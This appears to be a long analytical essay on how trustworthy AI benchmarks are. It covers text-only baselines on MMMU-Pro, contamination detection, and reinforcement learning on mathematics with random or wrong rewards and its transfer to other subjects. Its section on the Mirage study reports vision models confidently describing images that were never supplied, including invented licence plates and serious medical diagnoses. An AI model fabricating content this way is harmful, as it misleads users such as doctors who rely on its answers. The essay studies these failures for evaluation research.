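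The proof does not settle whether the GSM8K scores of 2021 to 2024 were sound. Those scores described other models, with different training data and, in most cases, much less reinforcement learning on mathematics. Phi-2's score was a few points too high regardless of what Claude can do three years later. A proof is also a different kind of evidence from a benchmark score, because a mathematician can discard any number of failed attempts and keep the one that Lean accepts, whereas a GSM8K score counts how often a model is right on its first try. A model could therefore help to prove a great theorem and still get school arithmetic problems wrong, such as the one about kiwis.

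The old scores can be judged only by testing the models that produced them, and most of the evidence from those models is favourable. The claim that a high GSM8K score showed an ability to solve new problems of the same kind held up for the leading models of 2024. It held up in part for the Phi and Mistral families, whose scores were several points too high. Mirzadeh and colleagues' experiments did not establish their hypothesis, and the Riemann proof does not refute it, because the hypothesis concerned the models of their time. New problems are still worth the expense because benchmark items continue to leak into the training data of base models in 2026.

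## Image questions answered without the image

Leading models of late 2025 answered nearly half of the questions in the MMMU-Pro benchmark correctly without seeing the pictures. MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU, a collection of college-level questions with pictures in 30 subjects, from art to engineering. Its leaderboard, Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), describes the questions as ones where "visual information is critical to finding the correct answer". On 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with a score of 90.64%. According to the leaderboard, human experts scored between 76.2% and 88.6% in the original MMMU research. Because models can answer many of the questions without the pictures, these scores are weaker evidence that models now understand pictures at least as well as experts do across most academic subjects.

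### The text-only baseline

A text-only baseline is a model's score on questions about images when it receives only the text. If a dataset asks what colour the banana is, and most of its bananas are yellow, a model can score well without the image.

Researchers have known about this problem for about a decade. According to *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), many questions in early datasets could be answered from language alone, which inflated the reported scores. Researchers responded with more balanced datasets in 2017 and, in 2018, with test sets in which the usual answers were no longer likely to be correct.

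Two benchmarks from 2024 used the text-only baseline to filter out questions. MMStar took 1,500 questions from older benchmarks after removing those that had leaked into training data or could be answered without the image. MMMU-Pro dropped the questions that a text-only model could answer and raised the number of options to ten (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026, *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*). Vals AI uses a four-option version of MMMU-Pro.

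Such filters become less effective as models improve. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) filtered multiple-choice legal questions until Claude Haiku 4.5 could pick the right option only 20.4% of the time with the question hidden. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, picked it 51.5% of the time. MMMU-Pro's filter may have weakened in the same way, since it relied on models from 2024.

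### What the Mirage study measured

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and sent them to models without an image or any warning that one was missing. A response counted as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. Versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt also told them to rely on the visual evidence, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a nonexistent crowd. Its diagnoses from nonexistent medical images leaned towards serious conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma.

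The researchers then ran four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks, with and without the images. Three were general: MMMU-Pro and two video benchmarks. The others covered radiology (VQA-RAD), microscopy (MicroVQA) and general medicine (MedXpertQA-MM). They defined the mirage score as

accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The average share kept on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

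Asadi and colleagues also write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Other figures in their paper contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro. On MicroVQA, it answered 335 of 1,042 questions correctly without images (32.1%) and scored 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images and 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points. Separate test runs might explain the discrepancy, but the images clearly improved this model's accuracy a great deal.

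The most quoted result concerns ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 of the benchmark's training questions with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test, it beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it had probably not memorised the test. It had learned patterns in how the questions and options were written.

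This shows that ReXVQA can be passed without the X-rays, but not that the larger models or the radiologists passed it that way, because only the small model is known to have trained on 100,000 practice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warned about this effect of training on the test task.

Benchmark designers usually look for questions that can be answered from the text alone by asking a model to guess, but a further experiment suggests that this method may miss some. GPT-5.1 did worse on most kinds of question when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, it scored lower with the guessing prompt in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in five. The researchers suggest that the model has two modes of reasoning, but they acknowledge that they inferred this from scores without examining the model's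 internal workings.

### Subtracting the lucky guesses

The mirage score gives models credit for guessing. Suppose that a model scores 60% without images and 80% with them on a test with four options per question. Its mirage score is 60/80 = 0.75. But random guessing would have scored 25%, so the model's knowledge is worth 35 points without images and 55 with them:

(60 − 25) / (80 − 25) ≈ 0.64.

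The correction matters most on yes/no questions like those Asadi and colleagues took from VQA-RAD. A model that scores 70% with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 0.71, even though it can't answer anything from the text. This may be part of why medical benchmarks looked so bad.

The next table applies the correction to the counts that the *Mirage* paper gives for MMMU-Pro, in its four-option form.

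| Model | Without images, % | With images, % | Mirage score | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model with images, was the least accurate without them.

*Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) made the same correction for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, on seven benchmarks. The ratio fell from 0.82 to 0.62 on the multiple-choice part of MMMU, from 0.83 to 0.27 on BLINK (a test of basic visual skills), and from 0.47 to about zero on MMStar. MMStar's filter therefore still works against a model of this size.

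Chance also affects the method that Asadi and colleagues propose for cleaning benchmarks, which deletes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 75% of MMMU-Pro. But if three models guessed independently among four options, the method would remove about 58% (1 − 0.75³) of any benchmark, even one whose text contained no clues. Real models' guesses are not independent, so the share removed because of lucky guesses is uncertain, but the 75% can't be read as the share of faulty questions.

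Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, used a less wasteful filter. They gave five models only the text of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks, eight times each, and removed a question if the average accuracy was above 50%, or 80% for yes/no questions. This removed 40.7% of the questions. Text-only accuracy on MMMU was 51.2%. They also removed questions that nearly every model answered correctly and questions with faulty answers. On the remaining questions, the average score of 27 models was 20.3 points lower, but their ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Asadi and colleagues had found that cleaning changed the rankings on two of three benchmarks, but they compared only three models. The original scores therefore seem to exaggerate how much models can do with images but still rank the models mostly correctly.

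### What a high ratio says about the model

An art historian can answer "Botticelli" to the question "Which Florentine painted this Birth of Venus?" without looking at the picture. If most of a test consists of such questions, the historian's mirage score will be close to 1, and the right conclusion is that the test is a poor measure of vision. The ratio depends on how many questions need the picture and on how much the test-taker knows. A new version of a model that had learned more facts but was no better at interpreting images could have a higher ratio than the old one.

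MMMU subjects differ in how much their questions depend on the image. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports that adding vision to a language model raised its accuracy in accounting from 36.7% to 56.7%, since the numbers needed for the answer are often only in the picture. In art, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 56.7%. Those percentages suggest only 30 questions per subject, so the drop in art amounts to two questions and may be due to chance.

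The cleaned benchmarks in the *Mirage* paper offer some evidence that models do use the images. Cleaning left 428 MMMU-Pro questions, none of which any of the three models had answered correctly without the image. With the image, the models got 67% to 73% of them right, which they could not have done from the text alone. On the remaining questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, the models scored only 15% to 23%, about what guessing among five options would give. Cleaning leaves the hardest questions and those with misleading wording, so these scores are not a fair measure of how well models read microscope images, but they give little reason to trust the original scores of 62% to 69%.

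Some readers took the study as criticism of the models themselves. Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, called it damning and wrote of the X-ray result that "you know something is deeply wrong". Asadi and colleagues conclude more narrowly that current tests often can't show whether models used the images, and they "do not claim that models never use images".

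Describing a missing image is a serious fault, whatever it implies about benchmarks. If an X-ray fails to upload, the model should tell the doctor so instead of giving a diagnosis. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) found mirage rates between 57% and 75% in 14 models across ten kinds of image question in *Detect Before You Leap*.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the fault to training. Let Q be the question, V the picture and A the answer. The best model that ignores the picture has a training loss higher than the best possible model's by

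H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H is the uncertainty about the answer given what the model has been told. If the question nearly gives the answer away, this difference is tiny, and training barely penalises a model for not looking. Training data also seldom includes a missing or wrong picture, so nothing teaches the model what to do with one.

The researchers therefore trained models on questions paired with the right picture, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind or a wrong one of another kind, with instructions to decline in the last three cases. In ten models, the mirage rate on missing or wrong pictures fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. However, one model, trained four times from different starting points, also refused 3.5% to 25% of questions with the right picture. A model can only answer a question about one chest X-ray and refuse the same question about another if it examines the X-rays.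 The models must already have been able to do this to some extent, since the method left their image encoders unchanged.

### Questions that words cannot answer

A more direct way to test whether a model uses the image is to set tasks whose wording gives no clue to the answer. CLIP's robustness tests were like this, because the list of possible labels was the same for every picture. Similarly, asking a model to outline the objects in a photograph doesn't tell it where they are.

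*How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Garjani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models on standard computer vision tasks, including finding and outlining objects, classifying images and estimating depth. Since most chat models can only reply in text, the researchers broke each task into a chain of prompts with text answers. None of the models came close to the best specialised systems on any task. They were better at identifying things than at geometry, though reasoning models such as o3 improved on the geometric tasks. The researchers still call them "respectable generalists", which is fair given that they were presumably trained mainly on image-and-text tasks. These results are evidence that the models of 2024 and early 2025 had real but limited sight.

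Ye and colleagues built a test that models can't pass from the text alone. Each pair of pictures shows labelled points on a grid and comes with a single question, such as what the x-coordinate of point K8 is. The point is in a different place in each picture, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both. A model that doesn't use the pictures gives the same answer twice and gets no credit. Every model they tried scored zero without the images. With images, Qwen2.5-VL got 45.5% of the pairs right in its 3-billion-parameter version and 76.8% in its 7-billion version.

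The same study shows that gains in benchmark scores can mislead as much as high scores can. The researchers trained these models by reinforcement learning on geometry problems, but replaced every diagram with a plain grey rectangle. When tested with real diagrams, the smaller model improved about half as much as it did when trained with the diagrams, and the larger one nearly four fifths as much. Most of the larger model's gain from training with diagrams evidently did not depend on seeing them.

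### Wrong labels and lost answers

Faulty tests can also make models look worse than they are. Several studies had found that chat models classify photographs much less accurately than specialised classifiers. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues checked how much of that gap came from ImageNet's labels and how much from the way testers scored the answers.

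Researchers relabelled 31,250 ImageNet test images, covering 625 of the 1,000 classes. Only 52% had exactly one correct label that matched the original. Another 38% showed objects from several classes, so a model could correctly name an object in the picture and still be marked wrong. About 4% contained nothing from any ImageNet class. The new labels raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 76.4% to 82.4%, while the best specialised classifier, EVA-02, stayed at 90%, so the gap between them shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7.

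The researchers counted every answer as correct for the 4% of images with no valid label, which raises every model's score. Leaving those images out would make the gap on the new labels about 8.0 points, so this choice explains little. More likely, classifiers trained on ImageNet had learned its labeling errors. On images whose single correct label differed from ImageNet's, GPT-4o was right 38% of the time and EVA-02 27%.

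The scoring method made a large difference for some models. A chat model asked to choose from 1,000 class names sometimes replies with a name that isn't on the list, and earlier testers had marked all such answers wrong. LLaVA-OneVision did this for 27% of the images. When Kisel and colleagues replaced each of these answers with the listed class closest in meaning, the model's accuracy on the original labels rose from 43.4% to 52.7%. GPT-4o gained only one point. Multiple-choice tests, by contrast, had favoured the models, because randomly chosen wrong options made the questions too easy. Accuracy fell by 10% to 15% when the wrong options were classes easily confused with the right one.

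Much of the reported weakness in classification was therefore an artifact, but some was real, because the specialised classifiers stayed ahead. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* also used ImageNet, so the classification gap it reports may be somewhat too wide. Wrong class labels don't affect its results for depth or geometry.

### Changing the picture to change the answer

A model can also recognise a picture from its training and recall the answer. Removing the image will not reliably expose this, because the model may need both the picture and the question to recall it. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, change the image instead. If the original photograph shows a 35 mph sign, they generate a version of the same street with a 45 mph sign. A model that remembers the question may repeat the original answer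 instead of changing it to match the new sign.

They made these variants in four steps:

1. They picked one of the wrong options at random as the new right answer.
2. GPT-4o wrote a detailed description of the picture that fitted the new answer.
3. An image generator drew the new picture from the description and from the outlines of the original, which kept the overall composition.
4. People discarded any picture that did not clearly support the new answer.

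To test the method, the researchers deliberately contaminated two open models by training them on the test questions. The table gives accuracy in percent on the 478 MMStar questions that remained after the last step.

| Model | Original pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, clean | 37.8 | 69.3 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, trained three times on the test | 54.3 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, clean | 62.0 | 78.2 |
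| Qwen2-VL-7B, trained three times on the test | 96.0 | 63.6 |

Every contaminated version did worse on the altered pictures, while both clean models did better. The clean models' gains show that the altered pictures were a good deal easier, so difficulty can't explain the contaminated models' drop. But the easier pictures also make the method less sensitive than it looks. A model that had memorised only a few questions could gain more from them than it lost from memorised answers that were now wrong, and would appear clean.

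The text-only baseline was a poor test of contamination. After three rounds of training on MMStar's answers, one version of LLaVA scored 8.7% on the benchmark without images, down from 19.4%. So text-only accuracy, whether low or high, isn't enough to establish whether a model is contaminated.

*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) tested four methods for detecting contamination. Two of them reported contamination in BLIP-2, an older model that could not plausibly have trained on the medical questions. The other two passed this check and found no sign that four open models had trained on VQA-RAD. If the same is true of the closed models in the *Mirage* study, their high text-only scores on that benchmark came from guessing and medical knowledge rather than leaked answers.

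### Models of late 2026

The newest models still fail at some visual tasks that people find easy. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,876 questions, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. It included only questions that three people had answered correctly and that could not be answered from the text alone. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of the questions in at least one of three attempts, but only 27.5% of those on counting. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 88.8% on MMMU-Pro, solved 10.7% of the counting questions.

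These scores understate what the models can do, because the team also removed questions that models already answered reliably. The scores show that the weaknesses exist, but they don't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter them. On Roboflow (2026), a vendor's test with real-world pictures, GPT-6 Astra scored 65.0% at detecting objects, fourth of 51 models, and 77.8% at reading text.

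The claim of expert-level visual understanding partly held up. Leading models get information from pictures, and for two of the three models in the MMMU-Pro table, that information accounts for more than half the accuracy above chance. But models can also raise their scores with knowledge that needs no picture, and a model can match experts' scores while counting objects badly. The X-ray and microscopy benchmarks provide the weakest support for the claim. A fair comparison with experts would also require the experts' scores without the pictures.

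Some newer benchmarks publish their own text-only baselines. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean counterpart to MMMU, reports that Gemini 3 Flash scores 45.2% with images and 20.4% without them. Vals AI has stopped running MMMU-Pro on new models because the scores are too close to the maximum. Its table doesn't include scores without images, so readers can't tell how much of Claude Fable 5.1's 90.64% depended on the images.

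## Reinforcement learning on mathematics and its effect on other subjects

Ye and colleagues' vision models got better at geometry even when grey rectangles replaced the diagrams in their training data. In June 2025, another team reported that some language models got much better at mathematics even though the training rewarded their answers at random.

The finding mattered because developers were relying on this kind of training to make models reason. They often train on mathematics because a computer can check the answers, and they hope the reasoning will also help with science, programming or everyday requests. That requires the gains in mathematics to be real and to carry over to other subjects.

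### How a checker trains a model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses problems whose answers a program can check. Most of the experiments below use a popular version called GRPO, which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, say eight.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. Software turns each reward r into an advantage, (r − mean) / standard deviation, where the mean and standard deviation are those of the eight rewards. If two answers are right, each of them gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.
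4. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Reinforcement learning trains the model without giving it worked solutions, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains it to reproduce them. These solutions often come from a stronger model.

### Gains from wrong and random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the checker with less and less informative ones. They tested the models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, scored 49.4% before reinforcement learning.

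| What earned a reward | Change in score, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often before training | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | +13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly did not improve or got worse when the rewards were random or wrong. Even for Qwen, correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, a contest whose questions date from after the models' training data was collected. The other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

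Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before the training, it did so in 65% of answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Under the wrong, random and format-only rewards, the share with code rose to about 90% or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" had a similar effect without any training, raising its score by 15 points. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. Rewarding wrong answers still helped on MATH-500 when answers with Python earned nothing, so code explains only part of the gain.

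A coin-toss reward can strengthen a habit even though random advantages average out to zero. Shao and colleagues attributed this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far a token's probability can move in one update, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 hits the upper limit at 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so clipping doesn't stop it from rising. Random rewards would then favour whatever the model already tends to write. In a revised version of the paper from February 2026, they state that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

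### Questions cut short

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen's training data had included the test questions. They gave models the first part of each question and let them continue. In one case, given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word (it asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power) and correctly answered 7.

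Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, neither model completed any question exactly, and Qwen answered 2% correctly. This is strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained MATH-500 questions, because a model could not otherwise reproduce their exact wording so often.

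Qwen answered more of the truncated questions correctly than Shao and colleagues had recorded for complete questions before reinforcement learning. Much of this difference comes from the chat template, the standard text that marks where a user's message begins and ends. Wu and colleagues found that the template considerably lowered the scores of Qwen's base models, which had not been trained on it. Most of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only returned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the level it had already reached without the template.

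Wu and colleagues then built a test that nobody could have leaked. Their program, RandomCalculation, generates arithmetic expressions of any length from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The answers often have many decimals, so a reward for exact matches would almost never be paid. They used a graded one instead:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

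Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct answer, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 8,586.0 and the model's answer is 8,586.5, it scores about 0.75.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step calculations and once with ten-step ones. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and outperformed the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and produced small gains at most, which faded on the longer problems. Performance collapsed when the rewards were reversed.

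Wu and colleagues concluded that data contamination was the main cause of the gains from spurious rewards. The cut-off questions show that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500, but the arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence for the conclusion than it appears. Besides being new, RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 because it consists of bare sums with long decimals and uses a different kind of reward. Random rewards might strengthen a habit that helps with word problems but not with those sums.

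### Looking for the memory inside the model

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with spurious rewards. It measured perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. As training with wrong rewards went on, the answers to MATH-500 became more predictable to Qwen, while the full text became less predictable. In Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable.

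The researchers next copied internal activity from the trained model into the original one, one layer at a time, and counted how many of the newly correct answers the original model then gave. The results suggested that recall of an answer begins in layers 18 to 20 and that later layers adjust to it. The researchers could strengthen or weaken performance on the contaminated questions by scaling certain neurons in those layers up or down. They found no such pattern in Llama or OLMo. The newer Qwen3-8B showed the same signs of contamination as Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

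The neuron experiment is good evidence that these layers help cause the gain. Whether they hold memorised answers is less certain, because Yan and colleagues treated every question that went from wrong to right as leaked. The model may have got some of those right because it wrote more Python or learned to present its answer properly. The MinervaMath problem set is another reason for doubt. Yan and colleagues chose it to study contamination because its scores changed so much, but when Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question, it completed only one of the 272.

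### Random rewards without leaked answers

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) did not accept contamination as the explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, they found that random rewards also helped QwQ-32B and a version of Llama trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. In one run, the Llama model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before training broke down. The small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve in the same way. They also argued that clipping did not cause the gains, because it affected at most 0.2% of tokens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and scores often rose when they switched it off. Shao and colleagues had reported the opposite, but also that runs without clipping varied a great deal by chance.

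Chen and colleagues' own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a strong model. If n of G answers are right, randomly assigned rewards take away an expected

n(G − n) / G

of the advantage that the right answers should have received. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if eight are right and 1.75 if 14 are. This fits their observation that training was smoother for stronger models. But n(G − n)/G is also the entire advantage that right answers would get from a perfect checker. On average, then, random rewards cancel the push towards right answers completely, however strong the model is. The formula can explain why a strong model's score fluctuates less, but not why it goes up.

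These experiments also do not rule out contamination. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the base model and the teacher of their Llama version were contaminated on MATH-500. The small Qwen model may also have seen the test and still failed, which suggests only that leaked answers are not enough by themselves.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provided better evidence in autumn 2026, using newly generated arithmetic problems. It compared two versions of OLMo-2-7B, saved shortly before and shortly after the start of mid-training, a late stage of training on selected, more task-focused data. Both versions trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each combination.

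| Version trained | Source of the stored answers | Score before, % | Average gain, points | Best final score, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training | Before mid-training | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| After it began | Before mid-training | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Before mid-training | After it began | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| After it began | After it began | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The problems were new, so leaked answers can't account for these gains. Since both versions were trained on the same answers and rewards, the difference must come from what the model had already learned. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' work on practice with a test's format suggests that mid-training is a likely source, because it includes material aimed at particular tasks.

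The 80% is the best result from 16 runs whose average gain was 4.5 points, and the best run can be identified only by checking answers. In another experiment, when Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens, a later OLMo version still improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% if the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Without that instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The model could hardly have learned arithmetic from meaningless questions, so the training had probably made it use skills it already had.

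Contamination, better formatting and reinforcement of behaviors the models already had probably all contributed to the gains on MATH-500, but nobody has measured how much each contributed. A higher MATH-500 score for a Qwen2.5 model is therefore poor evidence of new reasoning ability. The evidence for correct rewards is stronger, since they also produced gains on new arithmetic problems and the best results on AIME 2025.

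### Measuring what carries over

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 open reasoning models with the base models they came from. They sorted 12 benchmarks into three groups: mathematics, other reasoning (such as science, programming and planning) and tasks that need little reasoning (such as following instructions). For each group g, they averaged the relative gains over its benchmarks b:

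ΔR_g = average over b of (new score − base score) / base score

The Transferability Index expresses this gain as a percentage of the gain in mathematics:

TI_g = 100 × ΔR_g / ΔR_math

An index of 50 means that the model's relative gain on the group was half its relative gain in mathematics, and a negative index means that the model got worse on the group. Models trained by reinforcement learning consistently had higher indices than those trained by supervised fine-tuning, many of which got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

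These models also differed in size and training data, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. One learned by reinforcement learning from the correct answers alone, and the other by supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B. Both became much better at mathematics. On tasks that need little reasoning, the index was +29.3 for reinforcement learning and −41.2 for fine-tuning.

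The index divides by the base score, so one benchmark with a low base score can dominate it. Reinforcement learning raised the score on ACPBench, a planning test, from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of 511% that far outweighs the results on the other three benchmarks in its group. The paper reports an index for that group of 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 68.6 for fine-tuning, but recalculating it from the paper's benchmark scores gives about 84 and 86, which reverses the order. Without ACPBench, the figures fall to about 15 and zero. The +29.3 also depends mostly on one benchmark, CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, and would be about 5 without it.

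### The same problems, two models

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on mathematics problems taken from Huan and colleagues. The two studies share eight benchmarks outside mathematics. The table gives the change in Qwen's score in percentage points. The figures for Huan and colleagues' fine-tuning are from the version trained on long reasoning.

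| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning, Huan | Reinforcement learning, Cheng | Fine-tuning, Huan | Fine-tuning, Cheng |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +15.1 | +4.9 | +13.3 | +13.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +10.9 | +5.9 | −7.8 | −10.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | +54.7 | +11.8 | +57.9 | +7.5 |
| HEAD-QA (medicine) | +2.6 | +0.9 | −2.8 | +0.3 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | +18.2 | +41.8 | −8.3 | −10.2 |
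| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | +6.3 | +13.5 | −29.5 | +16.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | +0.8 | −6.6 | −26.9 | −44.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | +5.0 | −6.7 | −33.4 | −35.8 |

In both studies, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen's scores on six of the eight tests, including programming and science, while fine-tuning on another model's solutions sharply lowered scores on programming, instruction following and HaluEval. The planning results differ almost entirely in the starting score, which Cheng and colleagues measured at 54.3% for the same base model. After training, the models scored 65.4% and 66.1%. Most of the large planning gain in the earlier study therefore seems to come from how it tested the base model.

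They do differ on IFEval and HaluEval, where Cheng and colleagues found losses. Their wider set of tests also shows more damage. Reinforcement learning improved Qwen on eight of 14 benchmarks outside mathematics and made it worse on six, including two tests of refusing harmful requests. It improved Gemma on only four and made it worse on ten. Supervised fine-tuning lowered ten scores for Qwen and all 14 for Gemma.

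The Gemma result is a weaker refutation than it appears from the count. Reinforcement learning raised Gemma-3-12B-IT's MATH-500 score by only two points, from 80.9% to 82.9%, so there was little improvement that could transfer to other subjects. The model was also already trained to follow instructions, whereas the Qwen model was a base model, so the difference between their results could reflect the stage of training as much as the model family.

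### What the other scores measure

Some of these changes are weak evidence about knowledge or reasoning. HaluEval asks for "Yes" or "No", so a model that guessed would be right about half the time if the two answers were equally common. After fine-tuning, Qwen scored 2.3% in one study and 0.0% in the other. Scores that low almost certainly mean that the model had stopped answering in the required form, rather than that it had become so bad at telling true from false. Huan and colleagues give an example of how this happens. When they asked for a resignation email to a boss, the fine-tuned model filled its reply with "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", as if it were solving an equation.

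Gains can arise in the same way. Qwen's base score on CoQA was 10.0% in one study and 11.8% in the other, which is implausibly low for a 14-billion-parameter model answering questions about a supplied passage. Reinforcement learning may simply have taught it to give answers that the scoring program recognises.

In both studies, the fine-tuned models also had a disadvantage unrelated to rewards. They had to imitate another model's writing, while reinforcement learning trains a model on text it produces itself. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this difference is a major reason reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. They also used a learning rate 50 times higher for fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning. The two methods usually need different rates, but the larger steps could account for some of the forgetting.

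A control trained with random rewards would help explain the gains. If Qwen3-14B-Base improved as much on CoQA or LiveCodeBench with random rewards, learning mathematics could not be the reason. Neither team ran this control, although Shao and colleagues had already shown why it was needed.

### New reasoning or different choices

Cheng and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning mainly changes which method a model tries. They write the chance of success on a problem as

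Σ_z P(z) · P(right | z)

where z stands for a method, such as algebra or a search through all the cases. Suppose that algebra works 90% of the time on one kind of problem and searching 20%. A model that chooses algebra 30% of the time, and otherwise searches, succeeds in 41% of cases. If training raises the share of algebra to 80%, it succeeds in 76%, although it is no better at either method. On a different kind of problem, where searching works 90% of the time and algebra 20%, the same shift would cut its success from 69% to 34%. Transfer and forgetting can therefore have the same cause.

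For each of 240 questions, a language model classified the methods used in 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the trained model. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear in the base model's answers to the same question. Those methods might be new, but 16 answers are too few to rule out that the base model uses them occasionally.

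On AIME 2024, reinforcement learning raised Qwen's single-attempt success rate from 15.7% to 33.5%. But with 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 90.0% of the problems at least once and the trained model 83.3%. The gap is only two problems out of 30, so it is weak evidence that training made some solutions harder to find. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that the base model rarely solved, training raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Reinforcement learning can therefore make solutions practical to find even if it adds no new method.

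### Verdicts by model and training method

The claim that reinforcement learning on mathematics builds reasoning that helps in other subjects held up partly. The supporting evidence comes mainly from Qwen3-14B-Base trained with correct rewards, which improved at programming, science questions and planning in both studies. It did not reliably improve at following instructions or judging facts. The claim failed on most tests of Gemma-3-12B-IT, though the mathematics training had barely worked on that model.

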